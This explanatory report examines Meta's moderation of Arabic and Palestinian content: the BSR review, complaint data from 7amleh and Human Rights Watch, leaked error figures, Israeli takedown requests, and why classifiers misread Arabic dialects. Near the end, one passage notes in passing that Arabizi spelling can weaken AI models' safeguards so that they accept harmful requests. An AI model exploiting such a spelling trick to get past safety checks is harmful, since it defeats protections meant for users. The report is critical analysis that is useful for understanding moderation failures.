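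In 2026 7amleh went further with a study by Cristiano that accuses Meta of "platformicide", defined as the "structural and intentional erasure" of Palestinians' presence on social media. In the press release, *New Research Reveals Systematic Suppression of Palestinian Digital Content Across Meta Platforms* (2026), 7amleh's director, Nadim Nashif, blamed "deeper structural bias and racism" in Meta's moderation systems. According to a news agency report in The Express Tribune, *Report accuses Meta of systematically suppressing Palestinian content* (2026), however, the study does not conclude that Meta deliberately censored individual users.

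The study's data consists of users' own complaints, and Cristiano acknowledges that it cannot show whether Palestinian content is more likely to be wrongly moderated than other content. The complaints do show the same kinds of mistakes recurring over five years, which makes them hard to dismiss as isolated accidents. But they cannot establish intent, because either a careless or a hostile company could produce that pattern.

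There is also evidence against a general policy of erasing pro-Palestinian speech. In a 2023 report critical of Meta, Human Rights Watch acknowledged that the company allows a significant amount of pro-Palestinian expression and criticism of the Israeli government, but said this does not excuse the restrictions on other peaceful posts.

Much of the disagreement is about what "intentional" means. BSR looked for a wish to treat people differently, while the 2022 statement concerns a company that knows about a harm and lets it continue. Meta knew about the harm by September 2022, so whether it knowingly neglected the problem depends on how quickly and how well it acted afterwards. Proving that Meta wished to silence Palestinians would take other evidence, such as internal instructions, and neither BSR nor Cristiano produced any.

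In October 2023, Meta deliberately set a lower threshold for hiding comments in the Palestinian territories than anywhere else, knowing that this treated people differently according to where they lived. That closely fits BSR's own definition of intentional bias, though there is no proof that Meta acted out of hostility. BSR's finding of no intentional bias does not cover this decision, because its review had ended a year and a half earlier.

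### What violation rates can and cannot explain

In 2023, Meta defended itself by saying that more comments in the Palestinian territories broke its rules. That defense could apply to removals generally, since Meta should remove more Arabic posts if they break the rules more often. BSR itself thought Palestinians were more likely to violate the Dangerous Organizations policy because of Hamas's role in Gaza. Meta has also told a United Nations working group that balancing safety and free expression is especially difficult in conflicts involving sanctioned groups such as Hamas.

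Removal totals can't show whether moderation was biased, as a made-up example illustrates. Suppose equal numbers of Arabic and Hebrew speakers write 100,000 posts in each language, and Meta removes 80% of the violations in both. In Hebrew, 1,000 posts break the rules, and Meta also removes 0.1% of the harmless ones. There are two possibilities for Arabic. In the first, 4,000 posts break the rules, and Meta again removes 0.1% of the harmless ones. In the second, 1,000 posts break the rules, but Meta removes 2.5% of the harmless ones.

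| | Violating posts | Rightly removed | Wrongly removed | Total removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 1,000 | 800 | 99 | 899 |
| Arabic, more violations | 4,000 | 3,200 | 96 | 3,296 |
| Arabic, less accurate filter | 1,000 | 800 | 2,475 | 3,275 |

In both cases, Meta removes more than three and a half times as many Arabic posts as Hebrew ones. If Arabic posts contain more violations, harmless posts in the two languages are equally likely to be removed. If the Arabic filter is less accurate, Meta wrongly removes 25 times as many Arabic posts as Hebrew ones. The removal totals alone don't show which is happening, and no one had the violation counts for May 2021.

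BSR's main finding is harder to explain by a higher rate of violations, because it concerns mistakes. More violations do not automatically lead to more wrongful removals, and in the example they lead to slightly fewer. But they could do so indirectly. People who live under Hamas's government will write many harmless posts about Hamas that are easy to mistake for support, and a company may lower its threshold for removing posts where it expects more abuse. BSR warned that its comparison did not account for differences in violation rates, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from less accurate moderation of Arabic.

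A high violation rate, whatever its cause, does not justify removing a post that breaks no rule. If many people in a town praise Hamas, a local journalist who reports what Hamas said has still done nothing wrong. The violation rate might explain why Meta removed the report by mistake, but Meta would still owe the journalist a correction.

### Harmful posts that stayed up

Other critics complain that Meta removes too little, including in Arabic. Documents from late 2020, which a lawyer for former Facebook employee Frances Haugen gave to the US Congress, indicated that Facebook's efforts against hate speech in the Arab world were not working. The research group ISD helped Politico review some of the documents, according to ISD's *The Facebook Papers* (2021). ISD researcher Moustafa Ayad said that Facebook had too few Arabic speakers and that its AI did not work, particularly in Arabic.

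Gaps in moderation also harm women. CADE's *Arabic-speaking women face growing online harms as platform moderation gaps persist* summarizes Mahmoud Elmasry's analysis of abuse on several platforms. During Iraq's 2025 election campaign, someone used AI to put the politician Aliya Nasif's face into an explicit video, which remained available despite public denials and fact-checks. In Yemen, women facing blackmail reportedly struggled even to use Facebook's reporting tools, and local organizations had to intervene to get the material removed.

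These complaints and those about wrongful removals can both be true. A classifier that handles a dialect poorly will make both kinds of error, such as flagging a funeral notice and missing a threat. Changing its threshold would reduce one kind but increase the other, so a company that wants to reduce both has to improve the classifier or have competent people check its decisions.

Critics also say that Meta leaves up too much hostile speech in Hebrew. In its statement *Israel and Palestine*, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 complained that inflammatory Hebrew speech was "running rampant" two years after BSR's review, while Meta still over-moderated content about Palestine. In a 2025 report, 7amleh said that its AI tool had detected more than 2.5 million harmful Hebrew posts in 2024. Like other automated detectors, that tool will have false positives, so the figure is a rough guide at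 best.

BSR could not determine whether antisemitic content had increased in May 2021, because Meta did not record which group a hateful post attacked. Organizations that monitor antisemitism had found clear violations that Meta missed, although BSR could not verify their data. BSR also judged that Meta's moderators and policy staff knew too little about antisemitism and did not know some of the languages in which antisemitic posts appeared, including less widely spoken European ones.

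The same argument continued in July 2026 before an Australian royal commission on antisemitism. In January 2025 Meta had largely stopped searching automatically for less severe hate speech and begun relying on user reports. The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content* reports that Facebook's removals of hateful content fell 79%, from 5.8 million in the last quarter of 2024 to 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025. Meta's policy director, Benjamin Good, told the commission "I truly don't know" when asked to explain the drop.

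Removal totals can't show whether Facebook was leaving up more hate or making fewer mistakes. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, offered more direct evidence. Its researchers reported posts to Instagram that they considered hateful or extremist, and Instagram failed to remove 93% of them. Mistaken removals had also been a problem for Jewish users. Good said that after October 7, 2023, Jewish communities told him that Meta was removing posts in which they spoke out against antisemitism.

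The 2025 change may do little for Arabic speakers. Meta still searches automatically for severe violations such as terrorism, so it still automates enforcement of the policy behind many of the documented wrongful removals. Cristiano warns that Palestinians could face strict enforcement against their own speech and weaker protection from hatred directed at them.

### Government requests

The 2022 joint statement also criticized BSR for underestimating the Israeli government's role. It said that an Israeli cyber unit sent Meta tens of thousands of requests a year to remove content voluntarily, and that Meta had historically complied with about 90% of them. BSR had recommended that Meta publish the number of government reports about content that was legal but might break the company's own rules.

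Later figures for compliance are similar. Israel's State Attorney's Office put the rate at 92% in 2023. *Meta whistleblowers reveal alleged Israeli-led censorship global campaign targeting pro-Palestinian speech* (Ahmed, Rodelo and colleagues, 2025), an article for the news outlet Drop Site News, reported from leaked internal data that Meta had complied with 94% of Israel's requests since October 7. It accused Israel of directly orchestrating a sweeping crackdown on posts critical of the country. Responding to such allegations, Meta (2025) denied that it removes content simply because a government asks. The company said it first checks a post against its own policies and, if the post complies, conducts a legal review and then considers human rights.

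The Intercept's *Israel Asked Facebook to Censor Iran War Content, Internal Documents Show* describes documents that emerged in June 2026. During its war with Iran that year, Israel asked Meta to remove posts that mourned Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, supported Iranian retaliation or showed the impact of Iranian missiles. It also objected to posts expressing outrage at Israeli minister Itamar Ben-Gvir's visit to the Al-Aqsa Mosque. In some requests, Israel claimed only that a post broke Meta's rules, not that it was illegal.

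Meta granted some of the requests, though The Intercept could not establish why. A spokesperson said that anyone can report content and that Meta judges every report by its policies, whoever sends it. According to an unnamed source, Israel also asked Meta for a blanket ban on images of war damage on its territory, which Meta had so far declined to adopt.

A compliance rate of 94% does not show how many of the removals were correct. Israeli officials may be good at finding posts that break Meta's rules, or Meta's reviewers may be deferring to them. The Intercept found that requests about the Iran war reused wording about the October 7 attacks from earlier requests about Gaza. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, took this as a sign that Israel did not expect Meta to review its requests very carefully. Someone independent would have to examine a sample of the posts to find out whether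 the reviews are careful.

Even careful reviews could produce a lopsided result. If one government reports thousands of posts and its opponents report few, Meta will find more violations on the opponents' side. Meta's rules may add to the imbalance. Meta lists Iran's Revolutionary Guard as a dangerous organization, so supporting its missile launches can be a violation, while users are allowed to praise the Israeli and American militaries.

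In 2022, Meta accepted BSR's recommendation to publish figures on government reports, but it has not published them for Israel. In its final update on the review, Meta called the work "in progress" and said further news would come in its regular reports on the Oversight Board's recommendations. In its report for the second half of 2025, Meta said it had completed a similar recommendation from the Board and would give no more updates. It pointed to its reports on requests from European Union governments and from Türkiye, but gave no figure for Israel.

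### What Meta did with the recommendations

BSR made 21 recommendations. In September 2022 Meta agreed to carry out ten of them and parts of four more. It said it would assess whether another six were feasible, and it rejected only the proposal to fund legal research. Meta soon assigned its own experts to approve new blocklist terms, to prevent another error like the one with #AlAqsa, and launched a Hebrew classifier for hostile speech.

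Meta (2025), the company's final update, appeared in December 2025 and describes the position at the end of June that year. It counts 16 recommendations as implemented and one as in progress, with no further action on the other four. Five had still been open a year earlier:

| What BSR recommended | Meta's answer in 2022 | Status in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Route Arabic posts to reviewers by dialect or region | Assessing feasibility | Complete |
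| Strengthen the channels for urgent reports from partner groups and governments | Implementing in part | Complete |
| Publish the number of government reports about legal content | Implementing | In progress |
| Tell users exactly how a post broke the rules when it earns a strike | Implementing in part | No further action |
| Track hateful content by the group it attacks | Assessing feasibility | No further action |

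The total of 16 overstates how much Meta did in response to the review. It includes four things Meta says it was already doing before the review and had previously counted under "no further action". Meta also calls a recommendation complete when it has done only part of what it promised, although the update's overview describes all 16 as "fully implemented".

In the final year, Meta dropped two recommendations that matter to both sides of the argument. One was to give specific reasons for every strike. Meta said that it already did this in the vast majority of cases and had higher priorities than extending it to the rest. Yet fewer than a third of the complaints to 7amleh involved a rule that Cristiano's team could identify. The other recommendation concerned data on which groups hateful posts attack. Without that data, Meta can't say whether antisemitic or anti-Arab hatred is increasing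 on its platforms.

In November 2024, more than two years after the review came out, Meta launched a system that detects the dialect of an Arabic post and prioritizes sending it to moderators likely to understand it. This addresses one of BSR's main explanations for the wrongful removals. The system is also meant to adjust to sudden surges in demand, like the one in May 2021. Meta had concluded from an internal assessment that routing posts by dialect would make its moderation of the most serious Arabic content more precise.

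Routing by dialect can't help a post that no person reviews. A classifier removed the Al-Shifa video automatically, for example, and software rejected the appeal. Routing may still improve the classifier over time, because reviewers who understand a dialect should produce better training data. The system can also misidentify the dialect of a post, especially a short one, and send it to the wrong reviewer.

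Meta says it expects routing to reduce errors, but the update gives no error rate for Arabic from before or after the launch. In 2022, Meta told BSR that it already ran a "robust accuracy program" that covered the Arabic market and checked decisions made by people and software. Meta therefore probably has data showing whether its moderation of Arabic has improved, but it hasn't published that data.

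## How often is Arabic content wrongly removed?

No published figure shows how often Arabic content is wrongly removed. BSR found more over-enforcement per user in Arabic than in Hebrew but gave no rates, and Meta publishes its accuracy only globally. People therefore quote shares of flagged posts, appeals or complaints to advocacy groups, which are useful only when it's clear what each is a share of.

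### The leaked 77 percent

The best-known figure, 77%, comes from the internal Facebook documents that Haugen's lawyer gave to the US Congress. News organizations obtained redacted copies and reported on them in October 2021, but they disagreed about whether people or algorithms had made the mistakes. The Associated Press investigation carried by MPR News said human moderators flagged inoffensive Arabic posts as terrorist content 77% of the time. WIRED's *Facebook Is Everywhere; Its Moderation Is Nowhere Close* attributed the figure to algorithms for detecting terrorist content in Arabic, and dated the document to December 2020. EFF's *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026) also attributed it to algorithms, but said the posts were deleted, not just flagged.

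These versions would imply different rates of wrongful removal. If software flagged the posts and people then checked them, the reviewers may have cleared some of the harmless ones, in which case fewer than 77% of the removals would have been mistakes. If moderators made the final decisions, 77% may be the share of removals that were mistakes. Neither news report quotes the document's sentence or gives the sample size, so neither settles which version is correct.

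The 77% figure is an internal Facebook estimate and is now six years old. A company spokesperson told WIRED that the figure was wrong and that Facebook had seen no evidence of such poor performance. WIRED's report includes no alternative figure from the company.

The Associated Press's 77% figure is plausible as a false discovery rate, meaning that 77% of the Arabic posts flagged as terrorist content were harmless. Read literally, the AP's wording describes a false-positive rate, with moderators flagging 77% of all inoffensive Arabic posts. That can't be right, because Arabic was Facebook's third most common language, and its speakers would have noticed if the platform had treated three-quarters of their harmless posts as terrorism.

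The two rates can differ greatly. Suppose people write 1,000,000 posts in Arabic, and 1,000 of them break the rule against supporting terrorists. A classifier flags 600 of the violations and 2,009 harmless posts. Of the 2,609 flagged posts, 77% are harmless, but the classifier flags only 0.2% of the 999,000 harmless posts. The table also shows the results if violations were ten times as common with the same classifier, and if Facebook flagged posts by tossing a coin.

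| | Violating posts | Violating posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | False discovery rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, few violations | 1,000 | 600 | 2,009 | 77% | 0.2% |
| Classifier, more violations | 10,000 | 6,000 | 1,991 | 25% | 0.2% |
| Coin toss, few violations | 1,000 | 500 | 499,500 | 99.9% | 50% |

In this example, flagging posts by coin flip would do much worse than the classifier, although WIRED called the reported error rate "worse than a coin flip". When violations are rare, most of the posts that even a fairly discriminating classifier flags will be harmless. The false discovery rate falls from 77% to 25% when violations become more common, even though the classifier is just as likely to flag a harmless post. A high rate for Arabic would therefore not prove that the Arabic classifier was worse than one for another language, unless violations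 were about equally common in both languages.

A figure of 77% would still be unacceptable, because it would mean that about three out of four posts flagged as terrorist content had broken no rule, under a policy with unusually heavy penalties. Even at a false-positive rate of 0.2%, someone who writes 1,000 harmless posts in a year could expect about two of them to be flagged. The risk would be lower for someone who posts recipes and higher for a reporter who covers Hamas, because people who write about armed groups write most of the posts that resemble violations.

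The same papers contain an even higher error rate, for one user's posts. In 2020 Hosam El Sokkari, a former head of the BBC's Arabic service, found he could not livestream on Facebook. The company said that a 2017 post in Egyptian Arabic, in which he criticized a conservative Muslim cleric, promoted terrorism. Algorithms had flagged the post and human reviewers had agreed. According to WIRED, an internal investigation found that staff who reviewed a set of his posts had wrongly acted against them 90% of the time. Facebook later reinstated the posts.

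The 90% figure covers only one man's posts, which Facebook presumably examined because something had already gone wrong, so it can't serve as an error rate for Egyptian Arabic. It does show that human reviewers sometimes failed to correct the software's mistakes. The 77% could therefore have been close to the share of wrongful removals, even if it covered only what algorithms flagged.

### Nearly half of appeals

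The Associated Press and WIRED also differ on what the leaked documents said Facebook got wrong "nearly half" of the time. According to the Associated Press, the errors were in Arabic-language "takedown requests submitted for appeal", which presumably means removals that users had contested. WIRED reported that nearly half of the disabled advertiser accounts whose owners appealed had been shut down by mistake. The outlets may have been describing two findings or interpreting one differently.

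In both versions, the figure is a share of appealed decisions. It would match the share of all removals that were wrong only if people with good and bad cases were equally likely to appeal. People who think they have done nothing wrong have more reason to appeal. Suppose Facebook removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them by mistake. If users appeal 40% of the mistaken removals and 5% of the other 9,000, Facebook will receive 400 valid appeals and 450 invalid ones. Even if it decides every appeal correctly, it will reverse 47% of them, although only 10% of its removals were wrong.

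The appeals figure can also understate the error rate. In more than 300 of the cases that Human Rights Watch collected in 2023, users provided evidence that they had been unable to appeal, so these mistakes could not be counted as successful appeals. Appeal reviews can also repeat the original mistake, as when Meta's software rejected the appeal over the Al-Shifa video. "Nearly half" therefore shows that Facebook made many mistakes in the cases users contested, but it doesn't set an upper or lower limit on the error rate for all removals.

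### What Human Rights Watch collected

In October 2023, Human Rights Watch posted a call for evidence in English, Arabic and Hebrew on Instagram, X and TikTok. It asked users to email screenshots of the original post and any notice from the platform, and to say whether they had appealed. By November 28 it had received 1,285 reports. Its researchers excluded cases with too little evidence, cases unrelated to Israel or Palestine, and cases where they could not confirm that the content was peaceful, which left the 1,050 cases in its report.

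This screening makes the individual cases more credible, but it also means they can't yield an error rate. Human Rights Watch kept only cases it judged wrongful, so the collection contains no correct removals for comparison. The 1,050 cases are about 82% of the 1,285 reports, but that isn't an error rate either, because some of the excluded reports may have described real mistakes without enough proof, and people whose posts Meta had rightly removed had little reason to write in. To calculate a rate, Human Rights Watch would have needed to know how many posts about the war Meta had removed, or how many harmless ones users had posted.

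Human Rights Watch also judged posts by whether they were legitimate expression rather than by Meta's rules, so Meta could count some of the 1,050 removals as correct.

The cases Human Rights Watch collected are better evidence of a pattern. They include six kinds of restriction, among them removed posts, suspended accounts and unannounced losses of reach, and each occurred at least 100 times. So many similar complaints in two months are unlikely to be unrelated accidents. The total is probably an undercount, since the number of reports had reached 1,736 by publication and Instagram had removed comments in which users shared the email address for sending evidence.

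Only one of the cases involved support for Israel, but that doesn't mean Meta was a thousand times as likely to wrongly restrict pro-Palestinian posts. Supporters of Israel may have been less likely to see Human Rights Watch's call for cases or to trust the organization, although its data showed that the call had reached people in Israel. Most of the posts were in English, so the collection is better evidence of how Meta treated posts about Palestine than of how it treated Arabic.

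### What 7amleh's complaints show

The 3,520 complaints to 7amleh that Cristiano analyzed cover a longer period. The study also defines Palestinian content by its author or subject rather than its language. Only a quarter of the complaints were about the removal of a single piece of content. Another 34% were about suspended accounts and 30% about other account restrictions, so a count of wrongly removed posts would miss much of what users complained about.

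The study's percentages are based on several different totals, and the study does not always state which. The table lists the total that fits each percentage, along with the share recalculated using another total from the study.

| Count | Percentage in the study | Total that fits it | Share of another total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 926 decisions reversed | 26.3% | 3,520 complaints | 32.7% of 2,828 appeals |
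| 654 cases under the Dangerous Organizations policy | 57.2% | 1,144 complaints with an identifiable rule | 18.6% of all complaints |
| 1,355 appeals without a reply | 48.4% | About 2,800 appeals | 47.9% of 2,828 appeals |
| 14 removals that Meta admitted were wrong, before October 7, 2023 | 0.8% | About 1,750 appeals | 0.7% of 1,938 complaints |
| 248 removals that Meta admitted were wrong, after that date | 23.0% | About 1,078 appeals | 15.7% of 1,582 complaints |

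The reversal rate depends on which cases are counted. The 926 reversals are 26% of complaints, 33% of appeals and 63% of the appeals Meta answered. These shares are uncertain, because the outcomes in the study add up to 3,218, which is 390 more than the stated number of appeals. That number may leave out the appeals in which Meta upheld its decision and named the rule, since the study lists exactly 390 of them. If so, Meta reversed about 29% of all appeals and half of those it answered.

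None of these shares is the error rate for ordinary users. 7amleh belongs to Meta's Trusted Partner program, which gives selected organizations a direct channel for raising cases, and many users have no such help. A reversal isn't always an admission of error either, and Meta gave no clear explanation for 642 of the 926 reversals. The 1,355 unanswered appeals don't show whether the original decisions were right.

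The Dangerous Organizations policy accounted for 57% of the cases in which Cristiano's team could identify the rule. The share rises to about 61% if it includes 45 cases in which Meta applied this policy along with others. But the team could not identify the rule in two-thirds of the complaints, and in the rest it often had to infer the rule from the content. If terrorism violations are easier to recognize from a screenshot than other violations, such as spam, then 57% is too high an estimate of the policy's share of all complaints.

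For journalists, the share was 71% (128 of 180 cases with an identifiable rule). This fits the many documented cases in which Meta mistook reporting on a listed group for support, but it doesn't show how many of those decisions were wrong. Across all users, Meta restored content in 102 of the 654 cases under this policy (16%), compared with 26% of complaints in general. Cristiano takes the 102 restorations as clear evidence of inaccuracy. They do show that Meta made mistakes, but the lower restoration rate could mean either that more of these decisions followed the rules or that Meta is more reluctant to reverse a decision about terrorism.

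### Did accuracy fall after October 2023?

Cristiano concludes that Meta's moderation became less accurate after October 7, 2023, because the share of appeals in which Meta admitted a wrongful removal rose from 0.8% to 23%. The number of mistakes it admitted in restricting accounts also rose, from 3 to 49. Accuracy may well have fallen, since Meta had lowered its thresholds, but these figures can't show how much of either increase came from less accurate moderation.

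Meta explains in its account of false positives that a company that acts on more content will make more mistakes even if its precision stays the same. If 10% of removals are wrong, 10,000 removals include 1,000 mistakes and 50,000 include 5,000. More enforcement could therefore explain a rise in the number of mistakes, but not a rise in the share of appeals that succeed.

A change in which cases 7amleh appealed might explain part of that. The study's percentages imply that it appealed about 90% of complaints from before October 7 but only 68% of later ones. If 7amleh was overwhelmed and chose the strongest cases, Meta would have admitted more mistakes per appeal even if its moderation was no less accurate than before.

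Meta may also have become more willing to admit mistakes. The share of 7amleh's cases in which it restored content rose only from 24% before the war to 30% after mid-October 2023, while the share in which it admitted a mistake rose from 0.8% to 23%. The most likely explanation for most of the increase in admissions is that Meta began to acknowledge mistakes it would previously have corrected without comment.

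The study's summary also reports that restorations rose from 17 cases (2.2%) to 330 (44.2%). These total 347, far fewer than the 926 reversals the study reports elsewhere. The earlier 17 is the sum of the 14 wrongful removals and 3 wrongful restrictions that Meta admitted, so the comparison may cover mainly cases in which Meta acknowledged a mistake. The increase doesn't show that accuracy fell twentyfold.

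### Meta's move to AI review

These complaints mostly date from before Meta began replacing human reviewers on a large scale. In March, Meta (2026) announced a phased move to AI enforcement and said it would also rely less on outside contractors. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which cites the Financial Times, large language models have replaced about half of human moderation requests, and Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year.

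Meta's early results were good, but none of the published tests covered the Dangerous Organizations policy or gave a result for Arabic. The systems found scams, fake celebrity accounts and hijacked accounts that people had missed. In one test, they caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers and made over 60% fewer mistakes. A system that can spot a fake shop by its web address may still mistake a journalist's report about Hamas for praise of the group.

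In November 2026 Meta gave a broader figure, saying that in its latest tests the AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). The 13% is a relative reduction, so we can't tell from it how many mistakes remain. Suppose human reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, the AI would remove 87 posts wrongly and 990 rightly, and its false discovery rate would be about 8% instead of 10%.

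An overall improvement can also hide worse results in one language. Suppose 10 of the 100 human mistakes were in Arabic and 90 were in other languages. If the AI made 20 mistakes in Arabic and 67 in other languages, its total would be 87. Meta could truthfully report 13% fewer mistakes even though the number in Arabic had doubled.

The value of this result also depends on which reviewers the AI outperformed. Most Arabic review in 2020 took place in Casablanca, and an internal document described by WIRED called errors "virtually guaranteed" when staff there handled posts from outside North Africa. Making 13% fewer mistakes than a reviewer who can't follow the dialect would be a modest achievement. Meta says it tests its systems against its most experienced reviewers, which is a better standard if those reviewers know the dialect. But heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation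 instead of human reviewers* reports that the models' training data included past human decisions on appeals. A model trained on the decisions of reviewers who misread Palestinian Arabic could repeat their mistakes and still match their decisions in a test.

Meta employees told the Guardian that the AI systems struggled with nuance, particularly outside English, and often removed posts that should have stayed up. Some moderation teams had lost half their staff, and users found it harder to get mistakes corrected. Meta replied that the same rules apply to everyone and that users can appeal. The employees' warnings and Meta's test results can both be true, because staff who deal with failures see the worst cases, while an average across all languages may still improve. Neither side gave a figure for Arabic.

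Counts by outside groups don't establish how often Arabic content is wrongly removed. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that the monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the earlier pace. But like the complaints to 7amleh, the count depends on which cases the group hears about, and it covers events in places such as Brazil, Turkey and the United States. Without the number of accounts that Meta closed correctly, the count can't show whether the error rate rose.

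Appeals may become a less reliable check on these systems. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that users who had lost their accounts by mistake could often appeal only to AI. Meta had promised that people would make the final decision, which could still be true if AI handles only the earlier stages. But if similar models make and review a decision, the second may repeat the first one's mistakes, and a low reversal rate would then partly reflect the models' similarity.

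Worldwide precision has held roughly steady on Facebook during the change. On Instagram it rose from the more than 87% that Meta reported for the third quarter of 2025 to about 92% by mid-2026. However, Meta disclosed in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that a bug had briefly more than doubled the number of false positives in late 2025.

Meta reported that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States in early 2025. SMEX, a digital rights group based in Beirut, responded that this was partly because Meta had stopped looking for many less serious violations. A company that removes fewer posts will usually make fewer mistakes, whether or not its judgment has improved. Its precision can also rise if it stops enforcing its rules in the categories where it was least accurate.

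Meta already collects some of the data it would need to publish a figure for Arabic. Meta says the samples behind its worldwide precision figure cover several languages. To estimate the number of false positives, it measures precision separately for different kinds of violation. A figure for Arabic posts removed under the Dangerous Organizations policy might need a larger sample, but not a new method. The result would be a false discovery rate, which the leaked 77% also seems to be. It would not show the share of harmless Arabic posts that Meta removes.

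## Why do classifiers misread Arabic?

A classifier breaks a post into words or parts of words, compares them with patterns in its training examples, and produces a score even when much of the text is unfamiliar. Several features of written Arabic can make that score wrong, and so can mistakes by the people who label the examples. Researchers have tested some of these causes on their own datasets. No large platform has published such a test of its classifiers, so the evidence about platforms comes mostly from people who work for them or use them.

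### Unfamiliar words and changed meanings

*ArabicDialectSafety* (Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Moroccan who has accidentally cut some clothes borrowed from a sister and asks whether she will be upset. The words for "sister" and "cut" resemble their Standard Arabic equivalents, but *dyalha* ("her"), *wash* (which marks a question) and *ghadi* (which marks the future) are dialect words that may be missing from a classifier's training data. A classifier trained without them has a harder time distinguishing a worried question about an accident from a report of someone cutting a sister.

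Developers have little good text for training models on Maghrebi Arabic, the dialects of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia, which about 100 million people speak. *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024), a study for the US nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, quotes a researcher at a social media company who said that, because of this shortage, models trained on Moroccan or Algerian Arabic often perform worse than those trained on standard Arabic. *Navigating Dialectal Bias and Ethical Complexities in Levantine Arabic Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a similar shortage for Levantine Arabic, the dialect group that includes Palestinian.

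Other words are familiar but change meaning between varieties of Arabic. In standard Arabic *afiya* means good health, while in Morocco it means fire. People in the Levant thank someone for their work with *yatik al-afiya*, "may God give you health", which a classifier trained mainly on Moroccan posts could mistake for a threat. Elswah notes that *qar'a* is a bottle of water in Algeria and a pumpkin in Tunisia. Such words plausibly contribute to wrongful removals, but none of the tests described below isolates their effect.

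The evidence on unfamiliar dialect in general is better. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of the relevant dialect labeled each one as sexist or not. Two fairly small language models built for Arabic made more errors on the most dialectal quarter of comments than on the quarter closest to standard Arabic. The error rate was 12.5 percentage points higher for ALLaM and 19 points higher for Fanar. For OpenAI's much more capable GPT-5.6 Terra, the difference was under one point. It was also small for classifiers that the researchers had trained on about 1,500 comments from each dialect.

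Unfamiliar dialect therefore seems to cause errors that more data or a stronger model can largely remove, at least for this task. If the same is true when classifiers apply terrorism rules, Meta's move to large language models could reduce these errors.

### One threshold for every dialect

A classifier can treat a dialect's speakers worse even if it misreads the dialect only partly. Suppose that harmless posts in a familiar dialect have normally distributed scores, with an average of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.15. If the platform removes anything above 0.80, which is 3.33 standard deviations above the average, it removes about 0.04% of these posts. If harmless posts in an unfamiliar dialect average 0.45 with the same spread, the threshold is only 2.33 standard deviations above the average, and the platform removes about 1% of them.

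| Harmless posts | Share above 0.80 | Share above 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar dialect, average 0.30 | 0.04% | 2.3% |
| Unfamiliar dialect, average 0.45 | 1% | 16% |

These numbers are illustrative, and real scores rarely follow a bell curve. But a modest shift in the average can multiply the errors by more than 20, as it does here, because the threshold lies far out in the tail. Out of a million harmless posts in each dialect, the platform would remove about 430 in the familiar one and 9,800 in the unfamiliar one. If it lowered the threshold to 0.60 in a crisis, the ratio of wrongful removals between the dialects would fall to about seven, but the gap would widen from roughly 9,000 posts to 136,000.

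Even if the average score for harmless posts stays at 0.30, the classifier may score them less consistently in the unfamiliar dialect. If the standard deviation rises to 0.20, about 0.6% of them will exceed 0.80.

An unfamiliar dialect can also lower a classifier's scores, so more violations stay up. Scores are more likely to rise if most of the training examples in that dialect were abusive. Developers often find examples by searching for insults, and people insult each other in dialect. A classifier trained on these examples could learn to treat the dialect itself as a sign of abuse.

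### Spelling and Arabizi

*Jum'a mubaraka*, "blessed Friday", is a common greeting. Elswah shows how some Maghrebi users disguise it by leaving out the dots that distinguish Arabic letters and stretching the words with extra strokes and spaces. They do this because they believe that platforms censor them. People can still read the greeting, but software receives a different string of characters. Once a company retrains its classifier to catch the disguise, the unusual spelling may itself raise the classifier's score, and a harmless greeting could look like an attempt at evasion.

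According to Elswah, training datasets also contain too few examples of Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin script, and of posts that switch between Arabic and French within a sentence. A word may appear many times in the training data in Arabic script but never in the Latin spelling a particular user chose.

Published tests of Arabizi (Arabic written in Latin letters) mostly concern harmful text that gets through, rather than harmless text that gets blocked. *ArGuard Shared Task* (Alam, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that Arabizi can weaken the safeguards of AI models, so that they accept harmful requests. It's plausible that unusual spelling also causes false positives, but the evidence for that is much thinner.

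### Prayer, mourning and news

Extremists use the language of ordinary religious life. *Allahu akbar*, "God is the greatest", is part of daily prayer and a common expression of joy, but attackers also shout it. Many content creators in the Maghreb told Elswah that Instagram instantly hid any comment containing the phrase. A language-technology researcher at a social media company suggested that no one who knew its ordinary use had been involved in training the model. This was an informed guess, and neither the researcher nor the creators had tested whether the phrase alone caused the comments to disappear.

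The same overlap affects mourning and news, where *shaheed* and the names of armed groups are ordinary vocabulary. If the training data has many propaganda posts and few funeral notices, a classifier can learn to treat the shared words as signs of a violation. Many removals over *shaheed* resulted from Meta's written rule, not from a classifier's misreading, so they can't be used to estimate how often classifiers make this mistake.

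Bazaid and Zubiaga offer a partial test, on sexism instead of terrorism. One Egyptian comment told a "sister" that the hijab, or headscarf, is an obligation for Muslim women and not a choice. All three Egyptian annotators judged it not sexist, but GPT-5.6 Terra labeled it sexist. The study examined 89 comments that GPT-5.6 Terra had wrongly flagged as sexist but the specially trained classifiers had judged correctly. The largest group, 35 comments, was religious advice, mostly about women's dress or behavior. Another 22 were neutral discussions of gender roles, money or law.

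GPT-5.6 Terra received the same definition of sexism as the annotators, so a different definition can't explain all of these errors. The smaller classifiers were trained on the annotators' decisions, which may be why they handled religious advice better. But the researchers sorted only the errors by topic and didn't count how much religious advice GPT-5.6 Terra judged correctly, so the study doesn't show that the model flags such advice more often than other harmless comments about women.

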